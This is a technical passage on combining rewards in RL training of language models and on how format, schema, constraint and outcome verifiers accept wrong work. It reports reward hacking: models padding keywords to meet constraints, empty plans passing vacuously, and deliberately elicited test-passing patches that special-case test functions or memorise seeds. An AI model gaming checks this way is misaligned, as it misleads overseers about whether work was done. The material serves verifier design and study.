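*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to combine a rule with a reward model on mathematics problems, where the two make opposite mistakes. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check automatically, the best rule accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones. The reward model, at its most lenient setting, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

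Their method, HERO, divides the answers in a group into those the rule accepts and those it rejects. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores to a number s between 0 and 1. The reward is then

- −α + 2αs for a rejected answer
- 1 − β + 2βs for an accepted answer

With α and β both at 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The learned score can reorder answers within each group but can't rank a rejected answer above an accepted one.

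When every answer in a group fails the rule, the learned score alone determines which answers training reinforces. Tao and colleagues intend this, since such a group would have no influence on training if only the rule were used. If the training algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, keeping the learned scores within a narrow band doesn't limit their effect, because the division scales the small differences back up. The rejected answer with the highest learned score then gets a large positive advantage, even if it is only the most plausible mistake.

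In the HERO experiments, combining the rule with a reward model did more good than harm. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 2,000 easily checked problems, scored 66.3% on hard-to-check tests with HERO, against 57.1% with the rule alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. Grading only the rejected answers raised the score on hard-to-check problems from 62.2% to 68.4%, while grading only the accepted ones raised it to 65.2%. However, the rule rejects nearly a third of correct answers, so part of the gain may come from giving those answers more credit. An agent whose verifier seldom rejects correct work would benefit less from this grading, but a reward model that prefers plausible failures could do it just as much harm.

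### Weights that change during training

A policy has to learn the required format early on, and after that a large reward for format serves little purpose. The reward in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* therefore shifts weight from format to correctness as training proceeds:

R = (w_format × format + w_correct × correctness + length) / 3

The format weight falls from 3 to 2 and the correctness weight rises from 2 to 3. All three scores run from 0 to 1, so the maximum total is 2 throughout.

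At the start of training, a well-formed rollout of ideal length with no correctness credit receives a reward of 4/3, or 67% of the maximum. At the end, it receives 1, or 50%. Half of the correctness score is for choosing the right function and half is for how closely the arguments overlap with the stored ones, so a call to the right function with entirely wrong arguments can receive 75% of the maximum even at the end of training.

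The schedule changes the ranking between a well-formed rollout that is wrong and a correct one that breaks the format, when both are of ideal length. At the start of training the wrong one scores higher, by 4/3 to 1, and at the end the correct one scores higher by the same margin, provided that the verifier can still read a badly formatted call. But if every rollout in a group gets zero for correctness and has the same length score, GRPO gives the well-formed ones the same advantage at the end of training as at the start. The paper's main experiments vary how the model learns from errors but do not vary the schedule, so they do not show whether changing the weights helped.

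### Normalising each check separately

GRPO uses only the total, which loses information. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with groups of two rollouts scored on two checks, each worth 0 or 1. In one group, the second rollout passes one check, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, it passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. The second group's standard deviation is twice as large, so after GRPO divides by it, both groups get the same advantages, −0.7071 and +0.7071. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. Dividing by n, as in the earlier examples, gives −1 and +1.) Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that passing both checks should produce the stronger update.

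Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization or GDPO, reverses the order of the steps:

1. For each check k, subtract the group's mean score on that check and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives rollout i an advantage Aᵢ,ₖ.
2. Add these up for each rollout, with weights if the designer wants them: Aᵢ = w₁Aᵢ,₁ + … + wₘAᵢ,ₘ.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch, which contains many groups, and divide by their standard deviation.

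In the example, where the other rollout passes neither check, a rollout gets an advantage of +0.7071 for passing one check and +1.4142 for passing both. The third step keeps the advantages from growing as designers add more checks. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

GDPO cannot recover every distinction. Liu, Dong and colleagues also describe three rollouts, of which the first two pass only one of two checks and the third passes only the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The researchers expect GDPO to give non-zero values, but with equal weights it also gives zero, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites.

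Normalising each score separately also removes any preference a designer built into the size of the scores. TIER's answer score has a range of 5 and its format score a range of 1. After normalisation, the two count equally unless the designer restores the difference through the weights.

To test the method on tool calls, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on ToolRL's 4,000 examples. One reward, from 0 to 1, checked the format. The other, from −3 to 3, measured how closely the calls matched stored ones. They also tried a known variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation and gives different advantages to the two pairs in the example. The table gives BFCL results averaged over five training runs.

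| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| | GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.26 | 0 |
| | GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| | GRPO | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| | GDPO | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GDPO's lead over GRPO is consistent but small, at 2.63 points of accuracy for the smaller model and 1.67 for the larger. Neither model reached 5% on the multi-turn tasks with either method. The variant without the division never learned the format. One likely reason is that the range of its format reward was a sixth of that of the correctness reward, and the larger reward dominates without normalisation.

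Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, with one reward for the share of test cases passed and another for correct programs of limited length. They then added a third reward for programs that ran without an error, which an incorrect program can also earn. With GDPO, the third reward lowered the share of programs that ran into errors on all four test sets, in one case from 13.2% to 2.5%. But the share of test cases passed also fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. With GRPO, the share of test cases passed rose on three of the four, so adding the execution check doesn't always reduce correctness.

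### When every rollout fails the outcome check

Under the formulas Liu, Dong and colleagues use, the outcome check contributes nothing when no rollout in a group is correct, because every outcome score is the same. The advantages then come entirely from the other checks, so a well-formed failure still gets a positive advantage whenever the other rollouts in its group are badly formed. Liu, Dong and colleagues do not test this case.

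The size of that advantage can even increase. Suppose a verifier runs format, schema, execution and outcome checks, each worth 0 or 1, and a batch contains two tasks with four rollouts each. On the hard task, two rollouts pass everything but the outcome check and two fail everything. On the easy task, all four pass the first three checks and one is correct.

| Rollout | GRPO | GDPO, equal weights | GDPO, 0.9 of the weight on the outcome |
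|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, well formed but wrong | +1.00 | +1.34 | +0.16 |
| Hard task, fails every check | −1.00 | −1.34 | −0.16 |
| Easy task, correct | +1.73 | +0.77 | +2.43 |
| Easy task, well formed but wrong | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.81 |

With equal weights, GDPO reinforces the well-formed but wrong rollouts on the hard task more strongly than the correct rollout on the easy task. The well-formed rollouts score higher than the others on the hard task on three checks, and GDPO adds the three advantages together, whereas GRPO would have shrunk their sum.

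The last column shows a benefit of separate normalisation. In GRPO the weights have no effect on either group here, because the division comes after the weighting and cancels it. GDPO applies the weights after dividing by each group's standard deviation, so a designer can make the update from well-formed failures much smaller than the update from a success. This works only if the batch contains some successes. If every group in the batch resembles the hard task, the final division restores the advantages to +1 and −1. A policy that has just begun training on long tasks may produce many such batches. Separate normalisation can therefore reduce the influence of well-formed failures, but their advantage stays positive.

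### Smaller weights or a gate?

Liu, Dong and colleagues also compared two ways of making a hard reward take priority over an easy one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on competition mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is much easier than answering correctly. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first.

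With equal weights, a short wrong answer earns one point, the same as a long correct one. A designer who cares more about correctness can reduce the weight on length or award the length point only when the answer is correct. Liu, Dong and colleagues call the second option conditioning, which is a gate in the sense used above. The table gives results for problems from AIME, the mathematics competition. Before training, the model answered 55.4% correctly and went over the length limit 85.6% of the time.

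| Length point paid for | Weight on length | GRPO: correct (%) | GRPO: over the limit (%) | GDPO: correct (%) | GDPO: over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Any short answer | 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| Any short answer | 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |
| Correct short answers only | 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| Correct short answers only | 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

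Halving the weight on length barely changed how often the models exceeded the limit. Even at a quarter of the original weight, they kept more than 95% of their answers within the limit and scored below the untrained model. The gate loosened the length constraint much more than lowering the weight did and, with GDPO, raised accuracy above its starting point. With the gate in place, smaller weights also had a clearer effect.

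These differences amount to one or two problems, since the competition's 2024 papers contain only 30. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4% at equal weights, but left GRPO's at 68.3%. GRPO gained from the gate only when the weight on length was also reduced, reaching 70.6% at a weight of a quarter. The experiment therefore supports combining a gate with a suitable weight more than it supports using a gate alone.

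The weights may have little effect partly because of the cancellation described earlier. When every answer to a problem is wrong, GRPO reinforces the short ones at full strength, whatever the weight on length. That can't be the whole explanation, because the weights do affect such groups in GDPO, and halving the weight made little difference there too. A policy that can pass the length check very easily may keep doing so even for a small reward.

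The gate removes the length reward from every wrong answer, so a group without a correct answer has no influence on training. That is acceptable in mathematics if the policy already solves many of the problems. For an agent that almost never completes a long chain of calls, a gate on the outcome would make rewards sparse again. A gate on an earlier step, such as MATCH's on the tool name, is a compromise that lets the policy learn from failed attempts but still rewards some of them.

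### An objection to mixing rewards at all

Liang and colleagues argue that a better formula for combining the scores cannot solve the underlying problem. Sums, products and GDPO all reduce several scores to one number before the update, so training for the different aims makes conflicting changes to the same parameters. They think the resulting compromise serves each aim less well than separate training would, and they call this loss the multi-reward alignment tax.

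Their alternative, PRISM, trains a separate positive policy for each reward and one negative policy for outputs that do badly on any of them. To save memory, the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix tells the network which policy to act as. When the model generates text, each policy gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and PRISM combines them as

z = α₁z₁ + … + αₘzₘ − γz₋

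where z₋ comes from the negative policy and the weights satisfy α₁ + … + αₘ − γ = 1. A developer can change these weights after training. In one test, putting most of the weight on the format policy brought correct formatting to 98.08%, its highest level among the settings tried. The price is extra computation, because the network has to process every token once for each policy.

On BFCL, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PRISM reached an overall accuracy of 53.46%, against 52.13% for GDPO, 51.27% for the sum and 51.01% for the product. The model scored 49.27% before training. On a stricter measure of correctness, GDPO scored slightly higher than PRISM, 36.38% to 36.20%. These margins are too small to show that mixing rewards is a mistake.

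Another experiment by Liang and colleagues supports the objection better. They trained the same model on correctness alone, then added a reward for format, then one for length. As rewards were added, correctness fell clearly with GDPO and with the product, but hardly changed with PRISM. It also stayed fairly stable with the plain sum, although that model learned format and length less well. Adding rewards therefore appears to reduce correctness with some methods, but a designer who cares mainly about correctness might avoid most of the loss by using an ordinary sum.

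PRISM doesn't solve the problem of well-formed failures either. When every rollout fails the outcome check, the correctness policy can't distinguish between them, but the format policy still learns to prefer the well-formed ones, and both policies update the same network.

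## How can format, schema and constraint checks pass when the task is not done?

Each of these checks tests for a feature that correct work must have, but wrong work can have it too. For example, a correct purchase order must be valid JSON, but an order for the wrong part can also be valid JSON. Passing a check is therefore at best necessary for success, and passing all the checks is sufficient only if every possible wrong rollout fails at least one of them.

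Suppose a policy produces 100 rollouts, of which 20 are correct and pass every check. If a quarter of the 80 wrong ones also pass every check, 40 rollouts pass and only half of those are correct. In general, if c is the share of rollouts that are correct and q is the false-positive rate, the share of passing rollouts that are correct is

c / (c + q(1 − c))

Training can raise q without raising c. If q rose from a quarter to three-quarters, 80 of the 100 rollouts would pass, twice as many as before, but still only 20 would be correct. A developer who saw only the pass rate could not tell this from real progress.

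More checks help only if they catch different errors. Four checks that each let through half of the wrong rollouts would together let through one in 16 if they caught errors independently. But an order with only the quantity wrong passes any number of checks if none of them tests the quantity. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loss of information, in which the verifier compresses many features of the work into one score, so different behaviours get the same reward.

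### An order for four units

The purchasing task is to order 40 units of part P-117. Suppose the agent's order matches the correct one shown earlier, except that its quantity is 4.

| Check | Result for the order of 4 units |
|---|---|
| Format | Pass: it is valid JSON |
| Schema | Pass: 4 is a whole number, as 40 is |
| Constraint: approved supplier | Pass: S-04 is on the list |
| Constraint: delivery by Friday | Pass |
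| Constraint: total of at most $5,000 | Pass: the total is $400 |
| Execution | Pass: the system returns an order number |

The verifier accepts the order because none of these checks compares the quantity with the request. Each check works as intended, so a programmer would find no bug in any of them.

An order for 4 units may even pass more often than the correct order for 40. Suppose prices and stock vary, so that 60% of orders for 40 units pass every check and the rest go over budget or arrive late. Suppose also that 95% of orders for 4 units pass. If the verifier gives one point for passing every check, the average reward is 0.6 for ordering 40 units and 0.95 for ordering 4. Training then moves the policy towards ordering 4 units, which is always the wrong quantity.

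### Wrong values, wrong records and empty plans

The quantity of 4 has the right type but the wrong value. A schema can narrow a type, for instance by listing the permitted values, but the same schema has to cover every use of the tool. Another task may need 4 units, so the schema has to allow 4. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model for more than 200 internal applications at the company T-Tech. Logs of tool calls showed that the models already in use there usually chose the right function but made mistakes when filling in Russian arguments.

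Free text is especially hard to check because one message can have many correct wordings. Tsymboi and colleagues' benchmark of tool calls tests only whether a free-text argument is present. They acknowledge that a plausible but incorrect text does not lower the model's score on that measure. A training reward with the same rule would accept a message to a supplier that gave the wrong delivery address.

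A call can also succeed on the wrong record. If the agent orders P-171 instead of P-117 and both parts exist, the system creates the order and returns an order number. The execution check would catch an invented part number, because the system would return an error, but it does not catch a real number for the wrong part. The check also passes when an agent cancels the wrong order or changes the wrong customer's address.

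One-sided limits allow a different kind of failure. An agent can usually meet an upper limit on cost by doing less of the task. If the request is for 40 units at $100 each and the limit is $5,000, an order for 4 units passes. Adding a minimum of 40 units would reject that order but still accept one for 50, which costs exactly $5,000. The check has to require exactly 40 units to match the request.

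The extreme case is a plan that does nothing. These are the three purchasing rules in Python, applied to an empty list of orders:

```python
orders = []   # the agent ordered nothing

all(o.supplier in approved for o in orders)              # True
all(o.delivery_date <= friday for o in orders)           # True
sum(o.quantity * o.unit_price for o in orders) <= 5000   # True
```

In Python, as in logic, a statement about every member of an empty set counts as true (it holds vacuously). The other checks can pass vacuously too, because an empty list is valid JSON and an agent that makes no calls has no invalid calls or errors.

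An empty plan can also outscore a real attempt at the task. An agent that orders 40 units for delivery on Saturday breaks one rule, while an agent that orders nothing breaks none. If both plans are in the same GRPO group, training favours ordering nothing. A developer could require at least one order, but the verifier would still accept an order for a single unit.

### Longer checklists

Breaking the task into more requirements seems a natural remedy. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, analysed rewards of this kind, in which a language model judges each item on a checklist. Let Yₖ be 1 if a response truly meets item k and 0 if not. They define

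- strict success: S = Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Y_K
- partial credit: P = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_K) / K
- relaxation gap: P − S

The relaxation gap measures how much credit the average gives to incomplete work. For a response that fails only one of K items, it is (K − 1)/K. An order with only the quantity wrong therefore scores 0.8 on a list of five items and 0.95 on a list of 20, so a single fatal mistake lowers the score less when the list is longer.

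Checklists are meant to reduce noise by averaging many judgements. Dash and colleagues show that this helps only if the relaxation gap, the difference between the average item score and strict success, is small enough. Suppose a judge is right about each item 95% of the time, and an order meets four items out of five. The average score is (4 × 0.95 + 0.05)/5, or 0.77, although strict success is zero. A cruder judge that gave one verdict on the whole order and wrongly approved a fifth of all failures would give such orders only 0.2 on average. The checklist is no noisier than the cruder judge, but its average is much further from the truth for near misses.

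Multiplying the item scores instead of averaging them closes the relaxation gap, but it doesn't help when a requirement is missing from the list. If no item checks the quantity, the order for 4 units gets full marks under either formula. Dash and colleagues likewise conclude that a larger checklist cannot make up for a poor decomposition of the task.

### Training on constraints alone

Researchers have tested what happens when a reward omits the main part of the task. They take an ordinary request, add constraints that a program can check, reward the model only for meeting those constraints, and separately measure how well it answers the request.

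In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. They measured constraint-following on IFEval, whose constraint types they also used in training, and on IFBench, a new test with 58 constraint types they kept out of training. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge answers to general requests. The last row of the table shows a corrected reward, which also uses a reward model.

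| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on constraints alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on constraints and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on constraints alone improved constraint-following, even on the new constraint types, but made general answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the IFEval and IFBench answers against the requests with the constraints removed, and the answers from before training got higher ratings.

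In one example, a flower shop wants to know what price cut would maximise its profit. The constraints require at least 972 words, at least five uses of the word "interview", four other keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and did no calculation. All four constraints set only minimums, so the model could meet them by repetition.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same pattern in five settings, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, training on constraints raised the share of IFBench prompts for which the models met every constraint from 26.98% to 44.93%. Answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The smallest model's average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

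Some loss of quality might be unavoidable, because a constraint can make it harder to write a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. But Yoon and colleagues found that quality also fell, by 1.26 points, on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training. The model's earlier answers to those prompts were better and met the same constraints, so the constraints cannot explain the whole loss.

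The problem also affects evaluation. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, a released model, for an explanation that contained exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check. Three language model judges gave this answer an average of 2.00 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

### Adding a test of quality

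Pyatkin and colleagues' corrected reward uses a reward model to test whether an answer that earns constraint credit is also good. If V is the score for the constraints, S is the reward model's score and α is a threshold, the reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > α
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ α
- V if V ≤ 0

They set α to 7, roughly the reward model's average score over a large set of answers. This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench. They report the corrected model's results after 1,100 training steps, while their runs typically took about 2,000, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

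The formula still gives a higher reward to a poor answer that meets the constraint than to a good answer that misses it. With one constraint worth one point, the poor answer earns 0.5 and the good one earns 0. If no answer in a group is both good and compliant, GRPO reinforces the poor answer that complies.

Tsymboi and colleagues adapted this reward after their model learned a similar shortcut. They were training it to follow instructions in Russian, using programs to check the constraints. The average reward rose while the answers became much shorter. In one example, the system instruction asked for an acrostic, an answer whose lines begin with the letters of a given word ("EXAMPLE" in the English translation). The user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans has them. The model printed the seven letters, one per line, and never gave the answer,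 50.

They replaced the fixed threshold with a separate one for each prompt. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the threshold was the reward model's average score for those answers. Some prompts get higher scores than others, so a fixed threshold may be too easy for one prompt and out of reach for another.

There is only limited evidence that this restored quality. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the trained model scored 0.802 on a Russian version of IFEval when the threshold came from the larger model's answers, and 0.793 when it came from its own earlier answers. That test checks only whether answers meet the constraints, so an acrostic with nothing but initials could pass it.

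Tsymboi and colleagues tested the quality of the 32-billion-parameter model they trained to follow instructions. After reinforcement learning, its score rose from 92.45 to 94.88 on a public test of general answers in Russian, but fell from 66.00 to 64.34 on a test built from the company's own requests. They don't give scores on these tests for a version without the correction, so it isn't clear how much of the lost quality the correction restored.

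Yoon and colleagues tried to avoid the extra reward model. They used a copy of the policy from before training to calculate how probable each answer would be if the request had no constraints. A bare list of numbers is an improbable reply to a request for an explanation, so a low probability suggests the answer doesn't address the request.

Simply rewarding high probability failed because the smallest model learned to write long, repetitive and therefore predictable text. Its answers grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than with the constraint reward alone. The final method, CALIF, gives a bonus of 0.1 only if the probability lies between those of two answers from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. An answer above the upper limit gets no reward at all.

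Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint-following from 26.98% to 34.64%, and quality ended slightly higher than it started, at 4.59. The gain in constraint-following was less than half of that from training on constraints alone, but some of that larger gain came from answers that no longer addressed the request. A probability check is still only an indirect test of quality, as the model's repetitive answers showed.

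### Can a format penalty test reasoning?

Some designers add penalties aimed at specific shortcuts. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models to answer multiple-choice medical questions, with their reasoning between one pair of tags and their answer between another. They wanted to discourage two shortcuts: stating the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and writing the reasoning outside its section. The reward is

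R = 1.0 × B − 0.5 × A − 0.3 × L

The term B is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The term A measures how closely the reasoning section resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and applies only above a threshold. The term L is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

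Both penalties also check only form. One compares wording and the other counts words, so neither tests whether the medical argument is sound or supports the chosen answer. A model could avoid both by writing a few sentences of irrelevant medical facts in the right section. The penalties do discourage a bare answer, much as requiring at least one order would rule out an empty purchasing plan.

Tarek and Beheshti measured violations with the same two checks that set the training penalties, so their main results don't show whether reasoning improved. For Qwen2.5-3B, adding the penalties cut the violation rate from 23% to 5% on questions like those in training, while accuracy rose from 34% to 40%. For Llama 3.2-3B, violations fell from 11% to 6% on questions like those in training. On a different set of health questions, however, its violations rose from 32% to 36% and its accuracy fell from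 20% to 15%. Each test had only 200 questions, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Without the penalties, about 1% of answers skipped the reasoning and 13% had too much text before it. With the penalties, these rates were zero and 2%. Almost all the improvement therefore came from moving text into the right place. Because so few answers skipped the reasoning even without the penalties, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the penalty for skipping it works.

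Tarek and Beheshti also had two language models rate the reasoning in 50 answers, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.055, too low to be useful. In a survey, people tended to prefer the trained Llama model's answers to those of the model with no fine-tuning, but this preference could reflect the rest of the training as much as the penalties.

### When is a proxy unhackable?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a designer can rule out such problems. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. They consider all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities.

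Over that set, almost no proxy is unhackable. A proxy is trivially unhackable if it is constant, because it can never rise, or if the true reward is constant, because the true reward can never fall. Otherwise, as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) summarises the result, an unhackable proxy must be equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

The result depends on the fact that expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action. If N(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, its expected reward is the sum of

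N(s, a) × R(s, a)

over all states and actions. The counts N can be seen as a point in space and each reward function as a direction. Let u be the direction of the proxy and v the direction of the true reward, both of length one, leaving out any part of a reward that is the same for every policy. A small step in the direction u − v changes the proxy in proportion to 1 − u·v and the true reward in proportion to u·v − 1. Unless u and v are identical, the first number is positive and the second is negative. If the policy is free to move a little in any direction, some change will raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

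In the purchasing task, suppose the verifier gives 1 to an order that passes every check in the table for the four-unit order and 0 to anything else.

| Policy | Correct orders | Orders for 4 units | Orders that fail a check | Average verifier score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Moving from policy A to policy B multiplies the verifier's score by five and halves the true reward. This can happen even if only one kind of wrong order passes. If the verifier gave partial credit, the reward would still be hackable even with a perfect check on the quantity. With 0.5 for well-formed wrong orders, as in TIER, policy B would score 0.55 and policy A would still score 0.2.

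The theorem shows only that some such change from A to B exists among all stochastic policies, including policies that training may never reach. It does not predict that training will make that change, or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues also prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist if the policies are deterministic or the designer considers only a finite set of stochastic ones. *Correlated Proxies* calls the original definition too restrictive. It argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and specify how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking.

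The general result is a reasonable warning for language models, because they are stochastic policies and training changes their probabilities gradually. Adding more necessary conditions gives no guarantee while some wrong orders still pass. The practical risk depends on which wrong orders the policy can produce and how easily it finds them. Comparing the final order with the request would exclude many more of them than another check on form, if the comparison is correct.

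## When does the outcome check itself accept wrong work?

An outcome check that compares the final order with the request would reject the order for 4 units. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 rollouts were correct and 25% of the wrong ones passed. If adding an outcome check cuts that rate to 5%, 24 rollouts pass instead of 40, and 20 of the 24 are correct. The other four pass because an outcome check has limited information too. It may run a few tests, compare a database with a stored copy, match an answer against a key or use a language model's verdict. Each method accepts some wrong work and rejects some correct work.

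### Unit tests

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, an agent reads an issue (a report of a problem in an open-source project) and writes a patch (a change to the code). The verifier then runs the project's existing tests and those its developers wrote for their own fix, the reference patch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways for a wrong patch to pass. The tests may never run some of the code that the patch affects, or they may run it without checking the behaviour that matters.

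In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how many tasks have tests that accept a wrong patch. For each of 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 saw the issue, the tests to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the 127 patches that the model gave a confidence of at least 7 out of 10, and 25 patches, across 14 tasks, passed.

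A passing patch might still be a correct fix, so Rajan compared each one with the reference. Five had the same code as the reference. For the other 20, another model wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Eighteen of these patches behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. They came from 11 tasks, or 22.4% of the 49. The first version of the audit lacked this comparison and reported 28.6%, because it counted three tasks on which the attacker had only reproduced the correct fix.

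Some of the 18 patches were crude. In one task, the code was supposed to return the bytes stored in an object, but the attacker's patch returned the word "memoryview" for every such object. Another patch checked which function had called it and changed its behaviour only for two particular test functions.

How often the outcome check accepts wrong work depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The table gives the share of the 49 tasks whose tests accepted a patch that behaves differently from the reference. Its last column counts only differences on inputs the issue describes, because a patch that differs on other inputs may be a valid alternative.

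| Attacker | Any difference (%) | Difference on a case in the issue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0 | 10.2 |

The last row is closer to training conditions, because a policy in training would not see the reference. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and other projects may have better or worse tests. On R2E-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents, the tests accepted a wrong patch on 2 to 4 of 16 tasks. Rajan gives a range because only excerpts of those patches were stored in the audit, so they could not be rerun.

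These rates show which tasks have tests that could accept a wrong patch, but not how often an agent submits one without being told to cheat. Rajan examined patches that other developers had used as training data because they passed the tests. Among 873 patches that were not copies of the reference, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case in the issue. Many of those differences were harmless, such as the order of items in a list. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, including one that checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. Only models reviewed these patches, and a second model's review would put the share of wrong fixes between 6.4% and 10.5%. In a newer data set from NVIDIA, the share was 2.3% of 384 patches. All these figures are shares of accepted work, so they cannot be compared directly with false-positive rates.

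Adding tests can catch more wrong work, but it is easy to write tests that reject correct work. Rajan had a model write tests to block the attacker's patches. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. One faulty test required a function to decode special characters when its purpose was to encode them. In one run, a model judged that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one.

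Tests written by people also reject correct patches. Rajan reports that OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that did this. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) explains that some of those tests depended on a particular implementation, and others checked requirements that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI had chosen tasks on which models gave inconsistent results, so the rate for all 500 tasks is probably lower.

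### The final state of a system

When an agent acts on a database or a set of files, the verifier can inspect the result directly, but it needs a target for comparison, which can be too narrow or too loose. Suppose the stored solution to the purchasing task is an order from supplier S-04, but another approved supplier offers the same price and delivery date. A verifier that requires an exact match rejects a correct order from the second supplier. A verifier that checks only for one matching order misses side effects, such as when the agent also places a duplicate order or cancels somebody else's.

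*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a checklist that covers both problems. The target should include every state that a successful agent could reach, and the verifier should also check parts of the system that the task gives no reason to change.

The best-known example from Zhu and colleagues is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests by talking to a simulated customer and changing a database. Some requests in its airline section are impossible under the airline's rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never responds also leaves it unchanged, and the verifier accepted both. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for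 an agent based on GPT-4o.

Researchers have since repaired other faults in the benchmark. *SABER* (2025) corrected annotation errors and contradictory policies and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, dropping those with errors such as wrong passenger details in the answer key. According to the wiki article *Τ bench* on systems-analysis.ru, the maintainers added corrected task sets and a banking section in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated.

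These repairs don't appear to have fixed the do-nothing problem. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited 146 airline and banking tasks from the successor, τ²-bench, and found 23 airline tasks on which an agent that does nothing still gets full marks. The audited version was probably from March 2026 or later, because the banking tasks were added then.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the verifier on smaller mistakes. They removed one step from each task's reference solution or changed one value slightly, producing a near miss that the verifier should reject. On 33 further tasks, the verifier accepted at least one near miss, and on these tasks it caught an average of only 53% of them. It accepted every harmless variant of a correct solution, but the variants were simple, such as the reference with an extra lookup, so this result doesn't show whether it would accept a correct solution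 that takes a different approach.

An outcome check can miss errors when the deliverable has many parts to verify. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) reports an audit of 25 tasks from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. On 13 of them, the verifier checked the origin of records or the accuracy of their fields only partly or not at all. Eleven of those 13 tasks produced several records, while ten of the 12 tasks on which both were fully checked produced a single record or value.

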